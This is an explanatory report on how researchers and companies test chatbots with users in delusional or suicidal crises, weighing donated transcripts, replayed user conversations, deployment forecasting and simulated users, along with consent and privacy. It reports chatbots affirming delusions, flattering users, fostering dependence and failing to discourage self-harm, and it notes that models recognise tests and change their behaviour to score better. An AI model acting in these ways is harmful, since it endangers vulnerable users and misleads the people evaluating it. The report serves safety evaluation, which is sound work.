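About 64% of the original chatbot messages in the selected windows came from GPT-4o. But when the researchers ran GPT-4o through the test, it behaved much better than the chatbots in the transcripts. Delusional content fell from 86.2% in the transcripts to 50.3% in the test, sycophancy from 62.2% to 35.5%, and relationship behaviours from 67.0% to 36.0%.

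Much of this probably comes from how the researchers chose the windows. They looked for stretches in which the old chatbot had behaved badly, and a model's replies vary from one run to the next. If someone reruns the messages that drew a model's worst replies, the new replies will tend to be better even if the model hasn't changed. The rerun also lacked things that may have shaped the original replies, such as the system prompt, the chatbot's memory of other conversations and the exact version of GPT-4o.

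The original transcripts are therefore a misleading baseline for progress. GPT-5.4 cut delusional content by 70.6 percentage points compared with the transcripts, but by only 34.7 points compared with the GPT-4o rerun. Grok 4.20 produced 16.2 points less delusional content than the transcripts, but more than the GPT-4o rerun. A developer who wants to claim progress should compare two models in the same test.

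A separate experiment supports the concern about missing features. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 simulated conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5, some in the ChatGPT interface and some through the API, which programs use to send text to a model. They found large differences between the interface and the API. DelusionEval uses the API, so its numbers may not match what people encounter in ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues think the numbers may be too low for some real chatbots.

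### Long conversations and the privacy of the people in them

A window of twenty messages covers only a small part of a delusional spiral; one conversation in the archive runs to 5,067 messages. To test the effect of a longer history, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation before each window and gave them to GPT-5.4, one of the best models in the main test. When users had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added history and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages.

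A language model tends to imitate the text before it, so a long history full of delusional replies might lead it to produce more of them because of those examples rather than the length. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted an equation with two inputs: the number of added messages and the share of the old chatbot's earlier replies that already showed the behaviour. With that share held constant, each additional 100 messages raised relationship behaviours by about 6 percentage points and delusional content by about 4, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or facilitating harm.

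The jump to 41.1% still needs some caution because only windows with at least 350 earlier messages could enter that part of the comparison, whereas the 30.0% includes windows from shorter conversations. People who write hundreds of messages before a crisis may be harder to answer well at any length. The researchers repeated the analysis on a constant set of windows for delusional content and for discouraging violence, but not for self-harm. However, the researchers favoured windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, where added history should matter least, so the effect could be larger in windows that depend on it.

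Outsiders can't resolve this with the released data, because Moore and colleagues withheld the longer excerpts, which they could not reliably de-identify. A person might remain anonymous in 20 messages about physics, but over 370 messages they will probably mention a job, a town, an illness and a sister, and together these details make the transcript realistic and its author recognisable.

AI companies still receive text that is withheld from other researchers. To test GPT-5.4, the researchers had to send the conversations to computers outside Stanford's control. They had already used Google's Gemini to label the archive's messages. In both cases, software first replaced the identifiers it could find, but the researchers did not trust this process for the long excerpts. A university can run the whole test on its own machines if anyone can download the model's weights, but it can't do so with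 the most widely used chatbots. Survivors should know this before they agree to donate a transcript to a university.

One option is to test the model where the transcripts are stored. The Center for Humane Technology points to the US drug regulator's Sentinel System, in which health records stay with hospitals and insurers, and researchers send in questions and receive only the answers. Stanford could keep the long transcripts in a secure enclave, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse data but not remove it, and publish only the scores. A company would have to place a copy of its model there, which most would resist, but it would never need to receive the transcripts.

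De-identification can also make the short excerpts less natural. The software replaced names with invented full names, sometimes with professional titles, which look odd in casual conversation. In one published example, a user is reading Isaac Asimov's novel *The Caves of Steel*, and the software has renamed its detective. A chatbot trained on descriptions of the novel could detect the change. Moore and colleagues worry that such oddities may reveal to a model that it is being tested, and the Center for Humane Technology notes that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to score better. If that happens here, the scores would be too favourable. Running the same excerpts with more natural replacement names would show how much difference this makes.

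### What the data use agreement allows

The short excerpts are on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. To get them, researchers must accept Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026), which permits only "lawful, non-commercial scientific research". Recipients may not share the data, and everyone with access must have training in protecting research participants. Recipients may not try to identify or contact anyone in the data, link it to other sources in a way that makes identification more likely, or undo the de-identification. They also may not publish an excerpt if it would materially raise the risk that someone recognises a participant.

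In the agreement, Stanford University forbids recipients to use the data to build, test or refine a system whose purpose is to encourage self-harm, violence, delusions or other harmful behaviour. The agreement does not explicitly address systems meant to prevent such harm.

The terms would probably allow a university team to train a classifier on the excerpts and publish the results, since the dataset page lists the development of detection methods among the intended uses. But the agreement prohibits several uses by name, such as advertising and insurance, along with "other non-research deployment contexts". That phrase could cover a charity that runs the classifier on messages to its helpline, even though the charity would earn nothing from it and would be using only the classifier, not the excerpts themselves.

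The non-commercial requirement is even harder to apply to a chatbot company. The agreement doesn't define "non-commercial," so it is unclear whether a company's safety researchers could run DelusionEval for a scientific paper and then use the results to fix a commercial chatbot. Companies could easily afford the test, which costs between $34 and $228 per model, including the judge. But a strict reading of the term would prevent the companies best placed to repair their chatbots from using the test to do so. If the term is read loosely, a company could fine-tune on the excerpts and call it safety research, and the excerpts would then no longer be a valid test of that company's models.

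When access ends, a recipient must stop using the data and destroy local copies, but no clause in the agreement mentions the weights of a model trained on the data. Releasing a model that had memorised passages might break the ban on redistribution. The agreement also has no procedure for cases where a participant withdraws consent after other researchers have downloaded the excerpts.

Even an agreement without these gaps couldn't grant permission for training that the participants never gave. Stanford acknowledges that third parties may hold rights in the original transcripts, and it does not transfer those rights. On its website, SPIRALS invites people to share their transcripts "so we can understand risks and improve safety", which someone could reasonably read as covering a test, a classifier or a fine-tuned chatbot. A consent form that asked about each use separately would let participants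 allow a test but refuse a fine-tuned chatbot, and would give Stanford specific permissions to write into its agreement.

The size of the release is uncertain because the paper describes 677 windows and 16 codes, while the dataset page lists 725 windows and 18 codes. The two extra codes cover replies that validate the feelings behind self-harm or violence, and they may account for the 48 extra windows. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the data are available. Moore and colleagues write in the limitations section that they release the code but not the data, but their ethics statement describes a release of reviewed excerpts under a data use agreement. The dataset page supports the ethics statement. Anyone who reports a DelusionEval score should state which set of windows they used, because results from the two might not be comparable.

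### Who is missing

The archive contains chat logs from people who recognised that a chatbot had harmed them, still had the logs, and reached a researcher or a support group. In at least some cases a relative did this for them. All the usable logs were in English, and the few participants who gave their ages were between 30 and 55. The Center for Humane Technology warns that any donated dataset may represent only the kind of people who donate.

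*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* gives some idea of whom the Stanford archive leaves out. The paper analyses 185 reports collected by the Human Line Project, 95 from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Raters judged delusions to be clearly present in 55.1% of the reports, so the archive, which requires delusions, might have excluded many of the rest. Thirteen reports concerned people under 18. Loss of insight, meaning that the person could not see that something was wrong, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand reports. The paper suggests that people in that state may be less able to recognise or report what is happening to them. They are also unlikely to donate a transcript as evidence of harm.

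Interviews can cover what happened outside the chats. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who said they had been through a spiral. Many had started with practical tasks and drifted into emotional support, role play or intensive collaboration. Some lost sleep or money, and some contacted outsiders or pursued patents for what they had made with the chatbot. These accounts agree with the transcripts but don't independently confirm them, because many of the Stanford participants also took part in the interviews.

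Moore and colleagues reran their main comparisons 18 times, leaving out a different participant each time, to test whether any one person was responsible for their results. No comparison changed direction. GPT-4o produced 34.7 points more delusional content than GPT-5.4 with everyone included, and the gap stayed between 33.3 and 36.1 points when any one person was left out. This is good evidence that a single heavy user did not produce the gap.

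The check is weaker for the rarer behaviours. Only six people supplied the windows for discouraging harm, where GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 41.4 points. Repeatedly resampling the participants and each person's conversations gave a plausible range of 25.1 to 54.1 points for that lead. GPT-5.4 is clearly better here, but the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

Leaving out one participant also can't reveal a bias that all 18 share. Most of them talked to GPT-4o, for example. A newer chatbot might draw people into delusions in a way that GPT-4o never did, and replaying GPT-4o's conversations wouldn't reveal it. The test will need new donated chat logs as chatbots change.

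OpenAI and Google gave the archive study credits for using their models, and OpenAI also made a gift. OpenAI then supported DelusionEval through its grant programme for mental health and AI, and Google supported it through an academic programme. Public and university money also funded the research. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models did best in four of DelusionEval's five categories, and an OpenAI model was the judge. Neither paper gives a reason to suspect that the funders interfered, and both are critical of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But a judge model might favour replies that resemble its own. GPT-5.1 and Gemini agreed about equally well with the human majority on messages that people had already labelled (kappas of .509 and .562), but this doesn't rule out favouritism towards new replies from GPT models. Scoring the same replies with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

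More donations would make the sample larger without making it representative. In their archive paper, Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers through secure repositories, and to include borderline cases in which the pattern of use looked worrying but nobody reported harm. Donations are unlikely to supply those cases, because people who were not harmed have little reason to join a support group or answer a survey about harm.

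## How Anthropic and OpenAI replay their own users' conversations

Chatbot companies already store many of the borderline conversations that nobody is likely to donate. Anthropic and OpenAI both replay some of their users' conversations to newer models and score the new replies. Anthropic gets these conversations through a feedback button and OpenAI through an account setting, so users give much vaguer permission than a donor would.

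### A new Claude continues an old conversation

In December 2025 Anthropic published results from several tests on suicide and self-harm. In the easiest, Claude answered a single invented message from someone at clear risk. In the hardest, the prefilling test, Anthropic asked newer models to continue real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had sent through the feedback button. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

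| Model | Single invented message | Longer test conversation | Real conversation, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 scored only 1.4 percentage points below Opus 4.5 on single messages, but 55 points below it on the real conversations. Length probably explains some of this, since the two models were also 30 points apart on the longer test conversations. Still, a company that tested only single messages would have had little idea that Opus 4.1 usually failed to recover once a conversation had gone wrong.

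The prefilling test is hard because older Claude models wrote the earlier replies, sometimes badly, and the new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. The 91% therefore measures recovery, and Opus 4.5 might go wrong more or less often in a conversation it had handled from the start. Anthropic also ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive conversations, so the version on Claude.ai may do better.

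The same kind of test for sycophancy produced much worse results. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately 10% of the time, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of conversations. For sycophancy, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and did not filter for inappropriate replies. Some may have contained little to correct, so a model that carried on in the same way might get no credit. The task also differs because a user's delight with an idea doesn't warn the model to be careful, as a message about suicide does. The model has to become less encouraging partway through a friendly conversation that it reads as its own work.

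Anthropic attributes these results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back, sometimes more than users would like, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. In a different test, one Claude model plays a user for dozens of turns and another grades the conversation. All three 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on that test for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions. The newer models seem much less likely to start flattering someone, but still poor at stopping. That would matter to a user who is weeks into a delusional spiral when the company replaces the model.

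These figures are for models from late 2025. DelusionEval has since tested the later Opus 4.7, but it scores narrower behaviours, so its results can't be added to Anthropic's series.

### OpenAI's tests of hard cases

OpenAI's tests from October 2025 compare the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had not handled well. Each area tested had more than 1,000 difficult conversations, which were marked automatically. Clinicians separately compared the updated model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o.

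| Area | August GPT-5, acceptable replies | October GPT-5, acceptable replies | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

In the automatic test for psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Clinicians found a drop of 39%. They compared the update with GPT-4o, while the automatic test compared it with the August GPT-5, so the two figures measure different changes. Still, there are good reasons to give the clinicians' figure more weight.

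If a company picks conversations because its current models failed on them, the next model will tend to look better even if it is no safer, just as GPT-4o did when Moore and colleagues reran its worst conversations. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the automatic score may partly reflect that the model had learned the guides. A psychiatrist can notice when a reply satisfies the guide but would still upset a frightened person.

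More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. Some of the 170 wrote ideal replies or advised OpenAI on its approach, and OpenAI allowed one person to do several of these jobs, so the clinicians were not fully independent of the company.

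OpenAI also made a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in these conversations. For a later default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. The improvement came with a feature that gives the model short summaries of safety-relevant context.

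All these tests use deliberately difficult conversations, so a company can't use them to estimate how often its chatbot fails in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic.

### Forecasting failures before release

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, a method for estimating those ordinary rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results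 with the rates they had forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They used about 700,000 of these, all with GPT-5.4 after its release, to check the forecasts. The rest came from three earlier models, with about 200,000 from each.

The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. A person who wants to hide suicidal thoughts may well choose a temporary chat or opt out, so the sample could underrepresent the people most important to include.

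For categories of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's tests of difficult prompts. The simulation did less well on the three categories closest to survivors' experiences. The table gives failures per 100,000 replies.

| Type of failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
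|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three, OpenAI would have made a better forecast by assuming no change. The error on dependence is the most serious, because the actual rate was three times the forecast. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average.

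One clear advantage of real conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations. But the conventional tests were mostly coding tasks, exam questions and contrived dilemmas, so the comparison doesn't show how easily a model would recognise an invented conversation with a distressed person.

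### Why rare failures stay out of sight

A rate of 3.7 failures in 100,000 replies covers all conversations, including those about recipes and homework, so the rate can be much higher in conversations about suicide. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages, or 50 in 100,000, show signs of suicidal thinking. If all 3.7 failures were replies to those 50 messages, the chatbot would have failed in about 7% of its replies to them. This is only a rough illustration, because the two estimates come from different periods and use different definitions.

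OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous reply to 1% of messages that show signs of suicidal thinking. Its failure rate across all messages is then

0.0005 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000.

In a sample of 200,000 replies, the researchers should expect one such failure, with a 37% chance of seeing none. A model that failed twice as often would produce two on average, and the researchers could not reliably tell the two models apart. Signs of psychosis or mania are rarer, appearing in 0.01% of messages. If a model failed in 1% of those cases, that would be one failure per million replies, and the sample would contain none about 82% of the time.

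These failures would still affect many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Even if each sent only one message a week, the model would give about 4,500 dangerous replies a week to suicidal messages and 900 to messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

A kind of failure that nobody has thought to look for must be more common before the researchers can count on finding it. Williams and colleagues wanted at least 10 examples in their 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, allowed for up to 10 new kinds of failure, and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. The lowest rate θ that meets this standard satisfies

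Pr[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] = 0.05 ÷ 10.

The threshold is about 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000. A new kind of failure could therefore appear in more than a quarter of the replies to messages with signs of psychosis or mania and still fall below it. The researchers might notice the failure anyway, but they couldn't promise to. The calculation also assumes that their audit detects every new failure that turns up 10 times.

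Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately including more crisis conversations in future samples, then correcting the estimate for the skew. If all 200,000 replies answered messages with suicidal signs, a 1% failure rate would produce about 2,000 failures. To sample this way, OpenAI would have to sort its users' conversations by signs of distress, which would create a collection of some of the most private conversations it holds.

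Deployment Simulation also generates only one reply per conversation. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but a rate based on single replies can't show whether the new model would have led a user further into a delusional spiral or helped them out of it.

### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested whether they could use WildChat instead. This public dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the users explicitly agreed to let them collect and release de-identified transcripts.

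The researchers took 100,000 three-year-old WildChat conversations with long-retired models and had newer models write the last reply again. The results were surprisingly good for such old data. Their estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They could also use WildChat to identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

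WildChat is probably much less useful for the harms that survivors describe. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, which is too few for a delusional spiral to develop, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. If GPT-5.4 reinforced delusions as often on WildChat as in real use, 100,000 conversations would contain about five examples.

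Sheahan and Carroll also note that people who volunteer their chats may leave out sensitive ones. WildChat's users gave clearer permission than ChatGPT's did, but someone who knows strangers will read a conversation has good reason not to mention suicide in it.

### Testing, training and permission for each

Anthropic describes the conversations it receives through its feedback button as test material. It also trains Claude partly on people's feedback, but it doesn't mention the button when describing that training, so it's unclear whether those conversations are used to train Claude.

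Deployment Simulation is only a test, although OpenAI has used the results to decide what to fix. But the permission users give for it also covers training, so a user who would let OpenAI replay a conversation but not train ChatGPT on it has to accept both or refuse both. Separate settings would let users protect their privacy without dropping out of safety tests.

OpenAI's contractors do work that is closer to training. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes hundreds of people who read real users' prompts and rate several possible replies to each. Internal documents show contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. Many survivors want these changes, but a user who has left the setting on may not realise that a stranger will read the conversation to help make them.

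### Consent from someone in crisis

Suppose the man with the number plates presses thumbs up to show that he likes the chatbot's reply telling him to trust what he has found. He may not know that he is also sending the company everything he wrote about Ruth, and he is unlikely to guess that his conversation could become a test of how chatbots handle delusions. He may even press the button because of the delusion, if he thinks the company needs to see the message on the number plates.

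Doctors generally judge a person's capacity to consent one decision at a time, asking whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Neither suicidal thoughts nor psychosis automatically removes this capacity. A man who thinks number plates carry messages may still be able to decide about a blood test. But if he believes the chatbot is alive, he probably couldn't properly weigh whether to send his conversation to its maker.

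An outsider may not be able to tell which state a person is in. The Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes Jim, a sign-maker in England who became convinced that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was alive. He knew he was unwell and suspected the chatbot, but when he tried to explain, his family and doctors seemed to hear "something completely different". His family called paramedics and took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. If clinicians could miss how ill Jim was when they met him in person, a company can't judge his capacity to consent from a click.

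Users may have chosen the account setting that governs training months earlier, in good health, so there is less reason to doubt their capacity to consent. But they could not have known what they would later write. Individual ChatGPT accounts permit training by default, so some users never made a choice.

A company could set aside a conversation that its classifier had flagged, wait a few weeks, and then ask the account holder for permission to use it in tests. Jim recovered and was willing to tell his story to a newspaper, so he could probably have given a considered answer by then. This would be harder for Anthropic's feedback conversations, because users share them anonymously and the company may have no way to contact them.

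De-identification doesn't solve the problem, because it makes users harder to recognize without getting their permission. A woman who doesn't want a stranger to read about her suicidal thoughts may object just as much if the stranger doesn't know her name. De-identification is also unreliable. OpenAI runs conversations through software called Privacy Filter before contractors see them, but acknowledges that the software can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references.

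The companies have a good defense, at least for testing. They can replay a conversation without publishing it, and a judge model can mark the new answers without anyone reading them. The test may protect the next person who writes in the same state. Excluding everyone whose capacity was in doubt would remove the conversations in which a bad reply does most harm, and Anthropic might never have learned how badly Opus 4.1 recovered.

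That argument justifies running automated tests on the conversations of users who have not opted out, provided the company deletes a conversation when the user asks. It doesn't justify letting contractors read the conversations or training models on them, because both expose users to more risk and a company can test its models without doing either.

### Who reads the conversations

OpenAI's contractors can see whole conversations, though not usernames. According to Cox, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several replies. Some tasks come with a summary of the user's earlier activity, which can include where the person lives. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote. A person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing them. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses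 human review to improve its models.

The contractors are instructed to escalate tasks that raise safety concerns or contain personal information. This limits how widely a distressing conversation is shared, but a contractor has to read it before escalating it.

When OpenAI detects a user planning to harm someone else, a separate small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account or, if the threat is serious and imminent, refer the case to the police. OpenAI has said it does not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. One former reader said the job felt like reading people's diaries.

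### Why outsiders can't check the results

The people who read these conversations work for the companies or under contract to them. Because the conversations are private, independent researchers can't regrade the replies to check Anthropic's 91% or OpenAI's failure rates. OpenAI's rates also depend on using one of its own models to classify replies as failures.

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts easier to trust. They publicly registered predictions before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after the release but before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors that had made their method look better than it was. Readers can therefore check what OpenAI predicted, but they have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what happened afterwards.

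OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects signs of psychosis or mania in users. Even its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI does not know how the company estimated how many users show those signs, one member said anonymously in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished. The calculations above about rare failures use estimates from the same work, so they are no more certain than those estimates.

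In October 2026 Laura Reiley, Sophie Rottenberg's mother, urged OpenAI to let researchers see the conversations of users who have died (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). Companies could let an auditor apply its own scoring rules on their premises and publish only the failure rates. This would allow a check without handing over any transcripts, much as hospitals do with health records in the Sentinel System. Sheahan and Carroll propose that companies compare public datasets, collected with consent, with their private data, so that outsiders know how far to trust the public data.

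For now, most outside checks use conversations that researchers have written or simulated. An MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found that the company's updated model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, according to a *New York Times* article reproduced on the MIT Media Lab's website. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user whose delusions worsened, and found Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 consistently safe. Both results support the companies' claims that their newer models are better, but neither measures how often those models fail with real users.

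## Simulated conversations built from survivors' accounts

A researcher who can't get real transcripts can have a language model play the user. Suppose a newspaper reports on the man who found messages in number plates. The researcher could change him to a bus driver who finds instructions in the timetable, have a model write the driver's messages, and send them to any chatbot. Nobody would have to read what the man typed about Ruth. If such tests reveal the same failures as real transcripts, there is much less reason to ask survivors for theirs.

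### From forty reported cases to thirty invented users

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) began with 40 published accounts of people who developed or deepened delusions while using a chatbot. The accounts came mainly from journalism, court filings and clinical case reports. For each, the researchers noted what had made the person vulnerable and the role the chatbot had played, such as an oracle, a romantic partner or a substitute therapist. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 recombine these details into 30 invented people aged 17 to 68. One is a 22-year-old barista in Portland, Oregon, who has just had a breakup. She stops eating real meals and, in the delusional version, explains that the AI fills her up emotionally.

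Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, played these people in 16-turn conversations. Each user started with everyday requests, became mildly distressed, then struggled to cope, and in the last four turns hinted at self-harm, suicide or hurting someone else. The researchers varied how quickly the distress grew, but this made almost no difference. They also ran every persona both with a delusion and with the same distress but no delusion.

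Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, Llama-3.3-70B in 41%, and three smaller models in 53 to 61%. In the versions without a delusion, the rate was below 6% for all six chatbots.

The weaker models could recognise the distress. When the researchers had them rate it before replying, they nearly always rated it as moderate in the last four turns, with or without a delusion. But in those turns, OLMo-3-7B directed users to help in only 8.3% of its replies when there was a delusion, compared with 37.2% when there wasn't. A developer who tested it only on distressed users without delusions would have missed most of this problem.

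The researchers then tried seven ways of making the four weaker models safer. In five, the model assessed the user's distress or delusion before replying, wrote itself advice on how to respond, or did both. Of the other two, one gave the model a summary of the conversation and the other gave it a permanent safety instruction.

Assessing distress first worked well for users without delusions. It multiplied the odds of a more harmful score by 0.36, where 1 would mean no change. For users with delusions, the statistical model multiplies that figure by a further 2.69:

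0.36 × 2.69 ≈ 0.97.

The benefit therefore almost vanished. The summary made the chatbot less likely to direct the user to help, perhaps because the model was repeating the delusion to itself.

Only one method significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions. In this method, the model first judged whether the user was delusional and then wrote itself guidance for the reply. Its weakness is that the first judgment is often wrong. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns from users who were only distressed. A widow who mentions that she still talks to her late husband might therefore get a reply meant for someone with psychosis.

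### Two tests with scripted users

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues introduced Psychosis-bench, for which a clinician wrote all the user's messages in advance. It has eight pairs of scenarios, each scenario 12 turns long. The user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly in one scenario of each pair, and hides both behind reasonable-sounding requests in the other. The eight models tested confirmed more delusions, enabled more harm and suggested help less often when the user was indirect. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested help.

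An MIT team worked from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, had GPT-5 reduce each case to what the chatbot did and what happened to the person. GPT-5 then wrote five new versions for each of 24 combinations of age, gender and income:

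18 × 24 × 5 = 2,160 scenarios.

It also wrote the users' messages, following clinical models of how each condition gets worse. Four chatbots answered them. Among the replies that clearly helped or harmed, the share that helped rose from 52.1% in the first stage of a crisis, when the signs were still faint, to 65.4% in the fourth. The share then fell to 49.3% in the fifth and most extreme stage, which only the homicide scenarios had.

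Psychosis-bench is better evidence than the MIT study that chatbots miss indirect signs, because it compares two versions of the same story. The MIT study gave its judge model a description of the scenario, including the harm it was supposed to lead to, but not the earlier conversation. One simulated child, Mia, is delighted that the chatbot remembered her puppy's name and calls it her secret best friend. A friendly reply to her looks much worse when the description says she will become dependent on the chatbot.

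In both tests, the user's messages are written in advance, so the user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes. A replayed transcript has the same limit. The simulated users in *Lost in Delusion* respond to the new chatbot, so that test can show how a conversation develops after a good reply, provided the simulated users react as people would.

### What simulation controls and what it leaves out

Simulation can show the same person facing the same difficulties with and without a delusion, a comparison that survivors' transcripts don't provide. Aquilina and colleagues used this to separate the effect of delusion from that of distress. They had less control when comparing their safety methods, because each simulated user reacted to the chatbot's replies. The conversations diverged, and the methods no longer faced the same messages. The researchers suggest replaying the same prerecorded conversation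 history for each method, as DelusionEval does with real conversations.

Sixteen turns make about 32 messages, compared with 20 in a DelusionEval excerpt and an average of 82 in the Stanford archive's conversations. A researcher could make a simulation much longer and publish all of it, whereas Stanford had to withhold its long excerpts. Keeping the simulated user believable is difficult. Models playing a user from instructions alone tend to drift from their goals, as Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) note in *DIAL*.

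Simulated users are also less strange than real ones, who may express suicidal thoughts in ways a researcher would be unlikely to invent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for things like suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed the risk, but the chatbot interpreted the code correctly and offered crisis resources.

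The instructions can remove other things real people do. *Lost in Delusion* told its simulated delusional users to respond to validation with excitement or deeper conviction, and never to correct what the chatbot said about itself. Real users are less consistent. Allan Brooks doubted his discoveries, and Jim, the sign-maker who thought Grok was alive, was also suspicious of it. How a chatbot responds to such doubt could determine whether the person escapes the delusion. A simulated user who never doubts the chatbot's claims can't test that response.

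Aquilina and colleagues chose an open model to play the user because the closed models they tried often broke character after a harmful reply and flagged the content.

The clearest advantage of simulated conversations is privacy. Au Yeung and colleagues could put every Psychosis-bench scenario online without a data use agreement. Public scenarios, like published transcripts, may end up in a new model's training data, but a clinician can write replacements without waiting for another person to be harmed.

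It is less certain whether chatbots can tell that a simulated user isn't real. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which replays real chats rather than simulated ones, found that GPT-5.2 rarely took them for tests. The three simulation studies report no similar check. A model that Zhu and colleagues trained for the task could tell simulated users from real ones by patterns such as repeated phrases and unnatural changes of topic, but a chatbot without that training might not notice them. Real excerpts can also look artificial after de-identification, so the advantage of real text may be smaller than it seems.

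### Comparing simulated users with real people

Researchers usually check a simulation by asking clinicians whether it seems realistic. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians gave the simulated users' communication style a median rating of 3 out of 5, or "somewhat realistic". In *SimAI* (2026), thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated them above those from other simulators, but this doesn't establish how close the patients come to real people. *VERA-MH* (2026) notes that clinicians may judge realism by the therapy conversations they know, while people usually write to chatbots more directly.

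A better check is to compare the simulated conversations with human ones. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated patients with depression wrote more, varied less and improved faster than human patients. The simulated patients began to move on from their problems by about the third turn, whereas more than 40% of the human patients stayed stuck on theirs throughout the first 16 turns. However, the human conversations were crowd-sourced or acted, so real patients might differ even more from simulated ones.

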